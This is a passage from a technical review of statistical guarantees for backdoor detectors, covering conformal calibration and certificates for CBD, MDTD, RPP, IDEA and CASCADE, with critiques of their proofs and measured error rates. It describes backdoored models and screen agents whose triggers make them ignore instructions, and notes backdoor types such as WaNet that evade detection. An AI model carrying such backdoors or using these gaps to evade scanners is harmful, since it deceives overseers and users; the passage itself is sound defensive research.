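But Theorem 2 requires independent samples, and positions within one image are not independent. They share the same lighting and often the same texture or object. Even windows that do not overlap on the feature grid can depend on some of the same pixels, because each feature summarises a larger area of the original image.

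Suppose that one image in 1,000 shows a wire fence, which makes the detector fire at all 324 positions, and that nothing else makes it fire. The true rate per position is then 0.1%. A sample of 2,000 images will contain no fence about one time in seven. When that happens, treating the sample's 648,000 positions as independent gives an exact upper limit of 0.0005%, about 1/200 of the true rate.

Theorem 2's bound of 0.29% is so loose that it would still hold in this case. If more than 0.29% of positions fired, at least that share of images would contain a false detection. The chance of seeing none in 2,000 independent images would then be only 0.3%, however strongly the positions within each image depended on one another. The proof does not guarantee this result, which depends on these particular numbers.

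The same choice of unit arises in other fields. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an automated evaluator on 20 components and found no false alarms, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Splitting the same results into 54 finer units lowers the limit to 5.4%, but the paper based its safety verdict on the 20 components. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) also warns against treating repeated attempts at one task as independent trials.

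For a vision detector, it is safer to count each image once and call it a false detection if the neuron fires anywhere in it. If 2,000 independent images produce no false detections, the exact limit is 0.15%, even if positions within an image depend on each other. The same limit applies to the rate per position, because the share of positions where the neuron fires cannot exceed the share of images where it fires at least once.

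A low false detection rate per position does not guarantee a low rate per image. With 324 positions per image, a rate of 0.29% per position could mean a false detection in up to 93% of images, if each affected image had just one. An owner who wants to know how often ordinary pictures will trigger the detector therefore needs a count of the images with false detections. The test images must also be independent, so a hundred frames from the same video shouldn't count as a hundred tests. They must come from the same source as the pictures the model will process in use.

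## What can a scanner of whole models guarantee?

A scanner gives one verdict per model, so bounding its false-positive rate requires clean models rather than clean images. Defenders rarely have them because, as Xiang and colleagues point out, a defender with an accurate clean model for the task would use it instead of inspecting someone else's. For their scanner, CBD, the defender trains many clean models on a small set of clean images. These "shadow models" are less accurate than the model under inspection, but the defender can use their scores to estimate how a clean model would score.

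CBD guarantees an upper bound on how often it flags clean models. It must also flag a backdoored model if the trigger meets a certain condition.

### One noisy image per class

CBD's score is called the local dominant probability (LDP). The defender takes one image from each of the *K* classes, makes 1,024 copies of each with random noise added, and records how often the classifier assigns the copies to each class. Averaging these frequencies over the *K* images gives one number per class. The LDP is the largest of them:

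LDP = max over classes *j* of (*p*_*j*(*x*₁) + … + *p*_*j*(*x*_*K*)) / *K*,

where *p*_*j*(*x*) is the share of noisy copies of image *x* that the classifier puts in class *j*.

Suppose there are four classes and a clean classifier recognises every noisy copy correctly. Each class then gets an average of 25%, so the LDP is 0.25, the lowest possible value for four classes. Now suppose a backdoor makes the classifier assign 40% of the noisy copies from each of the other three classes to class 4. The average for class 4 is (3 × 40% + 100%)/4, so the LDP is 0.55. This can happen even though the noisy copies don't contain the trigger. If the trigger changes an image only slightly and still works under noise, the region the classifier assigns to class 4 must extend close to ordinary images, and some noisy copies fall into it.

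Clean models often score well above the minimum too. On house numbers, which have ten classes, 20 clean models had an average LDP of 0.445, with a standard deviation of 0.125. Over-representing one class in the training data didn't raise the average. For traffic signs, the noise had a standard deviation of 1.15, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1, and even a clean classifier may favour one class under noise this strong. The definition of the LDP therefore doesn't provide a threshold, and the defender has to set one from the scores of clean models.

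### Ranking a suspect among clean models

Suppose a defender has scores for three clean shadow models, and the inspected model is also clean. If the four models differ only by chance, each is equally likely to score highest. A scanner that flags the inspected model when it outscores all three shadow models therefore has a false-positive rate of 1 in 4, or 25%. With 19 shadow models, the rate would be 1 in 20, or 5%. The shape of the score distribution doesn't matter because the rule uses only the order of the scores.

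This is conformal calibration. It requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution (Kuchibhotla, *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, 2020). Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are some dependent scores. For example, if a random quantity shared by all four models raised every score by the same amount, the ranks would stay the same. Kuchibhotla breaks exact ties at random, whereas CBD counts only shadow models with strictly lower scores, so ties can only make it fire less often.

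With 100 shadow models and a significance level of α = 0.05, CBD flags the inspected model if it scores higher than at least 95 of them, which puts it among the top six of 101 models. A clean model that is exchangeable with the shadow models ranks that high with probability 6/101, or 5.9%.

The rate is above 5% because CBD's p-value leaves out the inspected model and counts only the shadow models that score at least as high. A model that scores higher than every shadow model therefore gets a p-value of exactly 0. The usual conformal p-value, given by Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, also counts the inspected model. A scanner using it would flag a model only if it ranked in the top five of 101, a rate of 4.95%. The theorem on false positives accounts for this difference and correctly gives 5.9%.

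### The rate for one calibration set

The 5.9% figure is an average over calibration sets, but a defender usually trains the shadow models once and keeps their scores. If those scores happen to be low, the threshold will be too low for every model inspected afterwards.

Xiang and colleagues therefore prove a bound on the false-positive rate given the calibration set. The bound comes from replacing each shadow model's score with its percentile among all the shadow models the defender could have trained. These percentiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If clean models under inspection score like shadow models, the false-positive rate is 1 minus the threshold's percentile.

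The 100 percentiles cut the interval into 101 gaps with the same average length. CBD's threshold is the sixth-highest score, so six gaps lie above it, and their combined length averages 6/101, or about 5.9%. This combined length varies from one calibration set to another, following a Beta(6, 95) distribution with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points.

Shadow models train on few images, and some get extremely high scores, which raise the threshold and let backdoors through. CBD can therefore discard the *m* highest scores as outliers. With *N* shadow models and *l* = ⌊α(*N* − *m* + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, the distribution becomes

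Beta(*m* + *l* + 1, *N* − *m* − *l*),

and its mean is (*m* + *l* + 1)/(*N* + 1). Discarding 20 scores out of 100 raises this mean to 25/101, or 24.8%, although α is still 0.05. Training more shadow models wouldn't bring it back to 5% if the defender kept discarding a fifth of them. The limit for an infinite number is 24%.

The theorem assumes only that, for any given value, the inspected clean models are at least as likely as shadow models to score at or below it, so the two score distributions can differ. Under this assumption, P(*Z* ≤ *q*) ≥ P(*B* ≤ *q*) for every *q*, where *Z* is the false-positive rate and *B* is a variable with the Beta distribution. A defender who wants 95% confidence over the choice of calibration set can use the 95th percentile of *B* as an upper limit on *Z*.

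### Where the measured rate reaches the bound

Xiang and colleagues measured the false-positive rate on three image collections with 100 shadow models each. The limits in this table follow from their theorem:

| Scores discarded | Mean of the limiting distribution | Limit with 95% confidence | Measured, CIFAR-10 | Measured, traffic signs and house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
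| 10 | 14.9% | 21% | 20% | 0% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 32% | 25% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, two of the measured rates are slightly above the mean. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since half or nearly half of all calibration sets can have a rate above the mean, and the test was small. Xiang and colleagues don't state how many clean models they tested. All the rates in their table are multiples of 5%, and some were deliberately set to 5%, a rate that is possible with 20 models but not with 50. If there were 20 clean models, CBD flagged four of them after discarding 10 scores and five after discarding 20 scores. If the true rates followed the limiting distributions exactly, results at least this high would occur 35% and 56% of the time, respectively.

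With so few models, the true rates are very uncertain. Five false detections among 20 models are compatible with any true rate between about 9% and 49%, at 95% confidence. There may therefore be some slack on CIFAR-10, but the results provide no evidence of it.

CBD made no false detections on the other two collections, but this is weak evidence of slack in the theorem's bound when CBD discards no scores. Even if its false-detection rate equaled the bound, it would have about a one-in-three chance of making no false detections among 20 models. When CBD discards 20 scores, that chance falls to 0.6%, so the true rate is evidently below the bound.

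That slack arises mainly when clean models score lower than shadow models. If the two have the same distribution of scores, and ties are negligible, the false-positive rate follows the Beta distribution exactly, with no slack. Xiang and colleagues checked the theorem in this setting by training 300 shadow models for traffic signs, calibrating on some and treating the rest as models under inspection. They repeated the draw 500 times for each calibration size, and the false-positive rates stayed within the predicted distribution. The detector neuron's bound allowed for the worst possible trigger, so an ordinary trigger could do much better than the bound. CBD does better than its bound only when clean models score lower than shadow models, and a defender has no reason to count on a large gap.

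Weaker shadow models widen the gap. When Xiang and colleagues trained them on only 100 images per class and discarded the highest 40 scores, the mean of the limiting distribution was 43.6%, but the measured rates were 5% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on the other two datasets. Weaker models produce higher scores, so CBD detects fewer backdoors unless the defender discards more of those scores. With only 20 discarded, the weaker models lowered CBD's detection rate for small patch triggers on CIFAR-10 from 75% to 35%.

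A second experiment used 50 clean models per image collection and again discarded a fifth of the scores. Its rate on CIFAR-10 was 6%, or three models out of 50, compared with an apparent five out of 20 in the earlier experiment. The ranges of sampling error overlap, and the experiments differed in training data and in how the researchers chose the noise level. A single measured rate is therefore a poor guide, even for the same scanner on the same image collection.

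### Relying on the threshold

Cutting the number of shadow models from 100 to 10 hardly changed the measured rates, but it weakens the guarantee. With a fifth of the scores discarded, the mean of the limiting distribution rises only from 24.8% to 27.3%, but the 95% confidence limit rises from 32% to 51% because ten models give a much less reliable threshold.

A defender who wants to be 95% sure that the false-positive rate is at most 5% needs at least 59 shadow models. With 59, CBD may flag only models that score higher than all of them. The calculation is the same as for 59 clean tests with no false detections. With 100 shadow models, the threshold can be the second-highest score. This is higher than the threshold that α = 0.05 gives, which is the sixth-highest score, so CBD will miss more backdoors.

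Verdicts that share a threshold also depend on one another. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, illustrates this dependence for p-values computed from the same calibration set. If a website scans 1,000 clean models with one calibration set of 100 shadow models and discards no scores, the number of false detections averages at most 59 over calibration sets. But if clean models score like shadow models, one calibration set in 20 gives an expected number of false detections above 100.

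Such a website may care more about what share of its alarms are false. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, keeps the average of this share below a chosen level, even though the p-values depend on each other. But the procedure works poorly with few shadow models. With 100 of them, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so at a level of 10% the procedure would flag either no models or at least 100 of the 1,000. Finding a handful of backdoored models would take thousands of shadow models.

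None of these limits holds if clean models under inspection score higher than shadow models. Xiang and colleagues support their assumption with histograms from four image collections and a theorem that, in a simple two-class case, a classifier further from the ideal has a higher expected LDP. But the assumption has to hold for the particular models that a defender receives. Khilar's scanner wrongly flagged two clean models that had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which shows how the assumption could fail. A defender may not know about such a difference or think to correct for it.

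### Which backdoors must set off the alarm?

CBD's other theorem gives a condition for certain detection. It uses three quantities besides the alarm threshold *c*. The noise has standard deviation σ. The largest change that the trigger makes to any of the *K* images is Δ, measured as the Euclidean distance between pixel values. The trigger's resistance to noise is π. To find π, add the trigger to each of the *K* images, add noise, and record how often the classifier still gives the backdoor's target class. The lowest of these *K* shares is π. CBD must then fire if

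Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(*c*)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645.

1. Noisy copies of an image with the trigger get the target class with probability at least π.
2. Removing the trigger moves the centre of the noise by at most Δ. However the classifier divides up the space of images, the probability of the target class can then fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ). This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on telling two distributions apart.
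3. The same limit holds for each of the *K* images and so for their average, which is never higher than the LDP. If the limit is above *c*, CBD fires.

If σ = 1.15, as for traffic signs, and *c* = 0.5, then a trigger with π = 0.95 and Δ = 0.75 guarantees an LDP of at least 0.84, so CBD is certain to detect it. If Δ is 3 instead, the theorem guarantees only that the LDP is at least 0.17. CBD may still detect this backdoor, because the actual LDP can be much higher than this minimum.

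The theorem also applies when CBD doesn't fire. In this example, a defender could then rule out, without knowing any trigger, every trigger that changes the chosen images by at most 0.75 and survives the noise at least 75% of the time on each of them. This conclusion treats the measured frequencies as exact, although measuring them on 1,024 noisy copies leaves a small sampling error.

The proof applies whether or not somebody planted the trigger. A clean model that had accidentally learned a shortcut with the same properties would always set off the alarm, which would be a false detection. Such shortcuts occur in practice. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes them as "natural" trojans, a complication that a US intelligence research programme encountered while developing scanners.

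### Certified and measured detection rates

Xiang and colleagues created 50 attacks on each of four image collections, using random patterns as triggers, to measure how many backdoors the theorem covers. The certified detection rate is the share of these attacks that meet the theorem's condition. Checking the condition requires knowing the trigger, so a defender with a suspect model cannot tell whether the model's backdoor, if it has one, is covered.

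| Collection | Certified, Δ up to 0.75 | Measured | False-positive rate | Certified, Δ from 0.75 to 1.5 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 98% | 100% | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 84% | 100% | 0% | 76% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | 40% | 72% | 10% | 28% | 84% |

A guarantee of detection is a lower bound, so slack here is the amount by which the measured detection rate exceeds the certified one. CBD detected every certified attack, as the theorem requires. The slack was zero for faint triggers on CIFAR-10 and 32 percentage points on TinyImageNet, the hardest of the four datasets.

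These certified rates are the best Xiang and colleagues found across all the noise levels and numbers of discarded scores they tried. A defender who has to choose these settings in advance should expect somewhat lower rates.

The certified rate can also fall while the measured rate rises. On TinyImageNet, larger triggers lowered the certified rate from 40% to 28%, while the measured rate rose from 72% to 84%. Larger triggers increase Δ, which makes the condition harder to meet, but Xiang and colleagues found that they sometimes also resist noise better, which increases π. The certificate allows for the least favourable shape of the classifier's regions, so a moderate gain in π may not make up for the larger Δ.

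The gap is widest for BadNet, a well-known small-patch trigger. On traffic signs, with a fifth of the shadow scores discarded, the certificate covered 15% of these attacks and CBD detected 90%. The patch occupied only four pixels, but each pixel has three colour values that can change by up to 1, so Δ can reach √12, or about 3.5. A faint chessboard pattern over the whole image changed each value by at most 6/255, which keeps Δ below 1.31. The certificate covered 85% of the chessboard attacks and CBD detected 95%. Comparing the certified rates would therefore greatly exaggerate how much better CBD detects chessboards than patches. Xiang and colleagues list the gap for BadNet as a limitation in their conference slides.

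WaNet attacks fall outside the guarantee. Their triggers are subtle distortions that differ from image to image and don't resist noise well, so π is low. Xiang and colleagues say that CBD can neither certify nor detect them. If CBD doesn't flag a model, that is therefore no evidence that the model is free of WaNet-type backdoors. Xiang and colleagues also argue that such backdoors would hardly survive in practice, because noise from the environment or a simple defence disables them. In their test on traffic signs and house numbers, classifying many noisy copies of each input and taking a majority vote quickly reduced the attacks' success with a negligible loss of accuracy, but this protects only users who run such a defence.

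The theory also leaves out backdoors with several triggers or several target classes.

### Other guarantees, and scanners without one

Xiang and colleagues present CBD as the first certified backdoor detector. A year earlier, Pham and Sun (2022) had published a method with a different guarantee in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*. It is designed to verify that a network has no backdoor with a given trigger size and success rate. The method draws random batches of five images and uses a conservative calculation of the network's possible outputs to prove, where it can, that no trigger of that size works on the whole batch. A trigger that worked on 90% of images would work on all five with a probability of at least 0.9⁵, or 59%, so such a proof would be possible for at most 41% of batches on average. If the method succeeds on clearly more than that, a backdoor that strong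 is implausible.

For one small network that classifies handwritten digits, ruling out such a backdoor took 95 batches for the digit 0 and 188 for the digit 2, with the statistical test's error probabilities set at 1%. Pham and Sun verified most of their clean networks. For some supposedly clean ones, however, the method produced working triggers with fairly high success rates, as one would expect if natural trojans are common.

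Later work on certificates has concentrated on training. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) and *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) both use randomness to guarantee that a limited attack cannot change a prediction. Xiang and colleagues see such certificates as a complement to CBD, because they cover weak attacks and CBD covers strong ones. They hope the two ranges of attacks will eventually meet, but a gap remains between them. Training certificates also don't help someone who receives a model that is already trained. *RPP* (2026) and *IDEA* (2026) apply conformal calibration to individual inputs.

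Most newer scanners of whole models have measured error rates but no proven bounds. *EntropyScan* (2026) tested a scanner for models that process both images and text on 96 clean and 96 backdoored models. It caught 97.3% of the backdoored ones, and its precision of 1.000 means it flagged none of the clean ones. If the clean models are independent, zero false positives among 96 limits the false-positive rate to 3.1% with 95% confidence, for models trained in the same way. This limit is tighter than the one CBD's theorem gives with 100 shadow models and α = 0.05, but it required 96 ready-made clean models. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) criticises evaluations that use only backdoored models and so report no false-positive rate.

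Measured detection rates also don't guarantee that a detector will catch weaker attacks, as *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* found for UNICORN. CBD's certificate covers any backdoor in the finished model if the trigger meets the certificate's condition, however much of the training data contained that trigger.

Calibration by ranking would work for any scanner that produces a score, including scanners of language models, if enough exchangeable clean models were available. Xiang and colleagues trained each shadow model for traffic signs in 39 seconds on a single graphics card, so 100 took about an hour. Each shadow model for TinyImageNet took 41 minutes, so 50 took about 34 hours. Most defenders could not train even a few dozen large language models for this purpose. Reese and colleagues report that methods based on a model's weights work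 best on smaller models when clean reference models are available, and they regard large language models as an unsolved problem.

Defenders could instead calibrate with clean models that others have published. For example, the language-model scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues could flag only models that score higher than all 13 clean models in their test. Its average false-positive rate would then be at most 1 in 14, or 7.1%, provided that the next clean model was exchangeable with those 13. Exchangeability is hard to justify when the next model comes from another company and has a different size and training recipe.

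## What can a detector that checks each input guarantee?

Defenders can usually collect clean inputs far more easily than clean models. An input detector needs no shadow models, because a few hundred ordinary images or screenshots are enough to set its threshold and bound its false-positive rate. Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023), in *MDTD*, calculate the bound from the mean and standard deviation of clean scores. Two detectors from 2026, *RPP* and *IDEA*, use conformal calibration, which ranks each new score among clean ones. CASCADE, the detector that Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, describe, ranks it among suspected poisoned samples instead. (A poisoned sample is a training example that an attacker has altered to plant the backdoor.)

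| Detector | What it checks | Error it bounds | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDTD | Inputs to a finished model | False detections | Clean scores follow a normal distribution |
| RPP | Training samples | False detections | Clean samples are exchangeable with the calibration samples |
| IDEA | Single actions of an agent that operates a screen | False detections | Clean actions are exchangeable with the calibration actions |
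| CASCADE | Pairs of images and captions used for training | Missed poison | Poisoned pairs are exchangeable with the suspected ones |

### A bound from the normal tail

MDTD scores each input by estimating the size of the smallest change that would alter the model's answer. Inputs with a trigger usually need a larger change than clean ones. The user estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores on clean inputs, and MDTD flags any input whose score is more than *k*σ from μ in either direction.

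Rajabi and colleagues assume that clean distances follow a normal distribution. Their worst-case bound is

P(the detector fires) ≤ e^(−(ζ + *k*σ)²/2σ²),

where ζ limits how much an input's distance can differ from that of the most similar clean input in the user's sample. With ζ = 0, the bound is e^(−*k*²/2), or 13.5% at *k* = 2. The exact rate for a normal distribution is 2.3% in the upper direction alone and 4.6% in both directions together. MDTD fires in both directions, so the bound is about three times its actual rate.

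The proof for one direction is short. If *Z* is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, the quantity e^(*k*(*Z* − *k*)) is never negative and is at least 1 whenever *Z* ≥ *k*. Its average for a normal distribution is e^(−*k*²/2), so the probability that *Z* ≥ *k* is at most e^(−*k*²/2). A sharper inequality halves this bound for each direction, so at *k* = 2 the bound for both directions together is 13.5%. But a user who assumes a normal distribution hardly needs a bound, since a statistics table gives the exact rate. Rajabi and colleagues use the exact rate to choose *k*. For a target of 15%, it gives *k* = 1.44, where their bound is 35%.

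A positive ζ makes the distances less certain, so it should raise the bound, but in the printed formula it lowers the bound. With ζ = σ and *k* = 2, the formula gives a bound of 1.1%, below the exact rate of 4.6%. The sign of ζ looks wrong, since the argument in the proof supports *k*σ − ζ, which gives 61%.

The formula for choosing *k* from 30 or fewer clean inputs also seems mistaken, because it uses the uncertainty of the mean instead of the spread of new inputs. Suppose the mean and standard deviation are equal, and a user with 25 clean inputs asks for a false-positive rate of at most 5%. The formula gives *k* = 0.41, and MDTD would then flag 68% of normally distributed clean inputs. The experiments used at least 100 clean inputs, so this formula didn't affect them.

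If the distances are not normally distributed, the 13.5% bound can fail. Chebyshev's inequality allows a false-positive rate of up to 25% at *k* = 2. For example, if 19% of clean inputs share one large distance and the rest share a small one, MDTD flags the whole 19%. Some other distributions barely raise the rate above that of the normal distribution. The exponential distribution, for example, gives 5.0%.

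Rajabi and colleagues' own data give a reason to doubt the assumption. They estimated a related distance, the radius within which noise leaves the model's answer unchanged. For 200 clean traffic signs, this radius had a mean of 0.308 and a standard deviation of 0.326. A radius can't be negative, but a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would produce negative values 17% of the time. For CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, the same calculation gives 46%.

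With a target of 15%, MDTD flagged between 0% and 16.2% of clean inputs on four graph datasets, such as molecules represented as linked atoms. It flagged 20.4% to 22.4% of 500 new audio clips. Audio rates that far above the target are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are within the 35% bound. On images, the rates ranged from 2% to 45.2%. If the image tests had the same 15% target, five of the 90 results would exceed the bound.

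MDTD's false detection rate also depends on how it estimates the distance. For one trigger on images of house numbers, a one-step estimate gave 45.2% false detections, while repeating the step gave 16%.

Keeping false detections low doesn't ensure that MDTD catches triggers. On flower images with a white square as the trigger, the one-step version caught 4.7% of triggered images and flagged 17% of clean ones. Flagging 17% of all images at random would have caught more triggers. Rajabi and colleagues point out that the dataset contains white flowers, which makes the square hard to distinguish.

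### A limit for every calibration set?

RPP looks for poisoned samples in a training set. The defender trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, then makes three copies of each sample with random noise added. For each copy, RPP finds the largest change in any class's probability, and the average of the three is the sample's score. A reliable trigger keeps the model's prediction stable under noise, so RPP treats an unusually low score as a sign of poison.

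Given *n* clean calibration samples and a chosen level α, RPP flags any sample whose score is no higher than the *k*-th lowest calibration score, where *k* is α(*n* + 1) rounded up. For *n* = 100 and α = 0.05, *k* is 6, and RPP flags a clean sample that is exchangeable with the calibration samples with probability 6/101, or 5.94%.

The theorem in *RPP* gives a limit of α + 1/(*n* + 1), which is 5.99% here. This limit holds on average over calibration sets, because rounding up adds less than one rank. But the theorem's limit is for a given calibration set, and it cannot hold for every such set. If all 100 calibration images happened to have very unstable predictions, even the sixth-lowest score would be high, and RPP might flag most clean samples. This is extremely unlikely but possible, so without further assumptions only a limit of 100% covers every calibration set.

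The error comes from a step in the proof that treats all 101 ranks of a new clean score as equally likely even after the 100 calibration scores are known. The proof later gives the false-positive rate a Beta distribution, the same one that describes CBD with 100 shadow models. Under that distribution, the rate is above 5.99% for 44% of calibration sets. The theorem also claims, correctly, that the probability of the rate exceeding α by any fixed margin goes to zero as *n* grows.

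In the main experiments, with α = 0.05 and *n* = 100, RPP flagged between 1.2% and 31.2% of clean samples across four image collections. Chance in drawing the calibration set can't explain the highest rates, since it would produce a rate of 31.2% only about once in 10 billion draws. The clean samples being inspected evidently weren't exchangeable with the calibration samples.

Class imbalance is one possible cause. In most of these experiments, the largest training class had between 2 and 200 times as many images as the smallest. A further experiment used calibration samples with the same imbalance as the training data. With a simple patch trigger, the false-positive rate averaged 6.1% over 24 combinations of image collection and imbalance, close to the predicted 5.9%. Individual rates ranged from 0.5% to 13.7%, and ten were above 5.99%, which is unsurprising if 5.99% is a limit only on the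 average.

Even with the imbalance matched, the rates reached 23% and averaged 10.9% across ten kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10. Another cause may be that the preliminary model trains on the samples under inspection but not on the calibration samples. Its predictions may be more stable on images it trained on, and RPP would then flag too many of them.

### A certificate that runs the wrong way

*RPP* also claims a guarantee of detection. According to its theorem, RPP must catch a poisoned sample if the trigger's size Δ is at least

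σ(Φ⁻¹(*p* − *u*) − Φ⁻¹(*r*)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and *p* is the probability of the attacker's target class when the trigger is present without noise. *r* is an upper limit on how often the model gives the target class when the image has noise but no trigger, and *u* is an upper limit on the poisoned sample's score. As in CBD's certificate, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

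The proof appears to establish the converse. It assumes a score of at most *u* and derives that the trigger must be at least the stated size. The algorithm sets *u* equal to the alarm threshold, so the proof shows that any poisoned sample RPP catches has a trigger at least that large, but not that RPP catches every sample with such a trigger.

For example, if σ = 1, *p* = 0.99, *u* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.1, the required size is about 2.8, so a trigger of size 3 meets the requirement. If noise disrupts this trigger half the time, the probability of the target class falls from 0.99 to about 0.5 on average. The sample's score is then about 0.5, ten times the threshold, so RPP does not flag the sample. CBD's certificate avoids this problem because its condition includes the trigger's resistance to noise.

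RPP's detection rates are therefore measurements without a valid guarantee. In the main experiments with patch triggers of size 0.8 or more, RPP caught between 84.5% and 100% of poisoned samples. Across ten kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10, it caught 89.0% to 98.8% when the classes were equally large, and 41.5% to 83.3% when the largest class had 200 times as many images as the smallest.

### One bound, fourteen detectors

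IDEA checks agents that operate a screen. The agent receives a screenshot and an instruction, and responds with an action such as a click. A backdoored agent ignores the instruction when a trigger appears on the screen. IDEA checks each step in three stages before the agent acts.

1. It measures how unusual the agent's internal state is. About 95% of clean steps are ordinary enough to pass without further checks.
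2. For the remaining steps, it replaces the instruction with others that name different parts of the screen, and separately blurs parts of the screenshot. It records how far each change moves the internal state.
3. It compares these movements with those of equally unusual clean steps. The score rises if changing the instruction has too little effect, or if blurring one region has too much.

The main experiment in *IDEA* used a small vision-language model with five kinds of backdoor and compared IDEA with 13 other detectors. Every detector got a conformal threshold with the same target, a false-positive rate of 1%, and the same supply of clean steps for calibration. Their detection rates still ranged from almost nothing to 97%:

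| Detector | What it measures | Average TPR | Lowest TPR for any backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | Effect of disturbing the input | 0.2% | 0% |
| Entropy | Uncertainty of the output | 0.3% | 0% |
| Cosine spectrum | Pattern of the internal state | 49.1% | 0% |
| Mahalanobis screen | Distance of the internal state from the clean average | 88.4% | 53.2% |
| IDEA | Effects of the instruction and of screen regions | 97.2% | 89.8% |

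These rates count only the steps on which the agent carried out the attacker's action.

Conformal calibration uses only the scores of clean steps, so it can't determine how many triggers a detector catches. A detector that raised alarms at random on 1% of steps would meet the same bound and catch 1% of triggers. Five of the 13 other detectors caught a smaller share than that on average. Two more, tested separately, met the bound but never raised an alarm, because many of their scores were tied at the threshold.

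A detector can score triggered inputs above most clean ones and still miss nearly all the triggered inputs. For a faint pattern covering the whole screen, TeCo gave a triggered step a higher score than a clean step 88.2% of the time, but it caught only 0.6% of triggered steps. The few highest-scoring clean steps set the threshold, and almost no triggered step scored above them.

The target level can also change which detector is best. At a target of 1%, IDEA's detection rate for the faint pattern was 89.8%, and the Mahalanobis screen's was 89.1%. At 0.5%, IDEA's rate fell to 56.9% and the Mahalanobis screen's to 71.3%. IDEA's threshold at 0.5% depended on only one or two calibration scores, and the paper claims reliable detection only at 1%.

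IDEA's measured false-positive rate was 0.6% to 0.8%, averaged over 20 random divisions of the clean data. In the worst division it was 7 out of 298, or 2.3%. The guarantee allows this because it limits only the average rate over calibration sets. Even if the true rate were 1%, seven or more false detections among 298 independent steps would occur about 3% of the time, so one such result in 20 divisions is not surprising. But steps from the same app may be similar, and therefore not independent. When the researchers resampled whole apps instead of steps, the 95% interval for one backdoor reached 1.2%, slightly above the 1% target.

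The 1% limit from conformal calibration is also an average over all clean steps, so false alarms can be much more common on unusual screens. IDEA flagged between 12.5% and 16.5% of the clean steps that reached its second stage, which were roughly 5% of all clean steps. A user who mostly works with ordinary screens would rarely see a false alarm, while someone with an unusual app could see one at about one step in seven.

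The researchers settled on IDEA's scoring formula after seeing results for the five backdoors, so they later tested it on two more backdoored models. IDEA caught 97.5% of triggered steps on the first and 88.3% on the second, with false-positive rates of 0.9% and 0.8%. The Mahalanobis screen did better on the first model, catching 99.8%, but it caught only 30.1% on the second, where another detector did better than IDEA.

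### Measured rates without a bound

Some detectors have a measured false-positive rate but no bound. *IDEA* cites a result from AdapAction, a peer-reviewed 2026 study of backdoors in screen agents. A defence based on a language model detected 38% of attacks whose harmful action varied with the screen, but also flagged 28% of clean cases. Flagging cases at random at that same rate would have caught 28% of attacks, so the defence was only slightly better than chance.

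If this defence produces a graded score, a defender could calibrate it on clean steps to bound its false detection rate at 1%. This would probably also lower its detection rate, and no theorem limits by how much. In a separate test for *IDEA*, a vision-language model that judged each step caught 48.1% of triggered steps for one backdoor and at most 2.8% for any other.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' language-model scanner did much better, flagging none of 13 clean models, but no theorem supports its threshold either.

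### Bounding missed poison instead

A conformal test keeps its starting assumption, the null hypothesis, unless the evidence against it is strong. In MDTD, RPP and IDEA, the null hypothesis is that an input is clean, so they raise an alarm only if the input looks unlike clean ones. CASCADE's null hypothesis is that a sample is poisoned, and it clears the sample only if it looks unlike poisoned ones.

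| | Null hypothesis: clean | Null hypothesis: poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict when the p-value is small | Poisoned | Clean |
| Error with a bound | False detections | Missed poison |
| Error without a bound | Missed poison | False detections |
| Reference data | Clean samples | Poisoned samples |

Chen and colleagues apply this test to image–caption pairs, which train models to match pictures with text. The attacker adds a trigger to some images and replaces their captions with ones that name a target, such as "An image of cat". These captions resemble one another, so CASCADE's score for a pair is 1 minus the average similarity between its caption and the captions of *q* reference pairs. A low score means that the caption looks like the poisoned ones. The p-value is

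(1 + the number of reference pairs that score at least as high) / (*q* + 1).

CASCADE clears the pair if this p-value is at most ε. If a poisoned candidate's score is exchangeable with the reference scores, each rank is equally likely, and CASCADE clears it with probability at most ε. Limiting missed poison to 1% would require at least 99 reference pairs, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*q* + 1). With fewer, the test would discard every pair it examined, clean or poisoned.

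The reversal makes sense when missing a poisoned sample does much more harm than discarding a clean one. A company training on millions of pairs can often do without some of them. The difficulty is that the reference data must be a representative set of poisoned pairs, and a defender who already had one would know a great deal about the attack.

CASCADE finds its reference pairs in the suspect data. It first measures how poorly each caption fits its image, then treats the *q* worst-fitting pairs as poisoned and the pairs that fit well as clean. It applies the conformal test only to the pairs in between.

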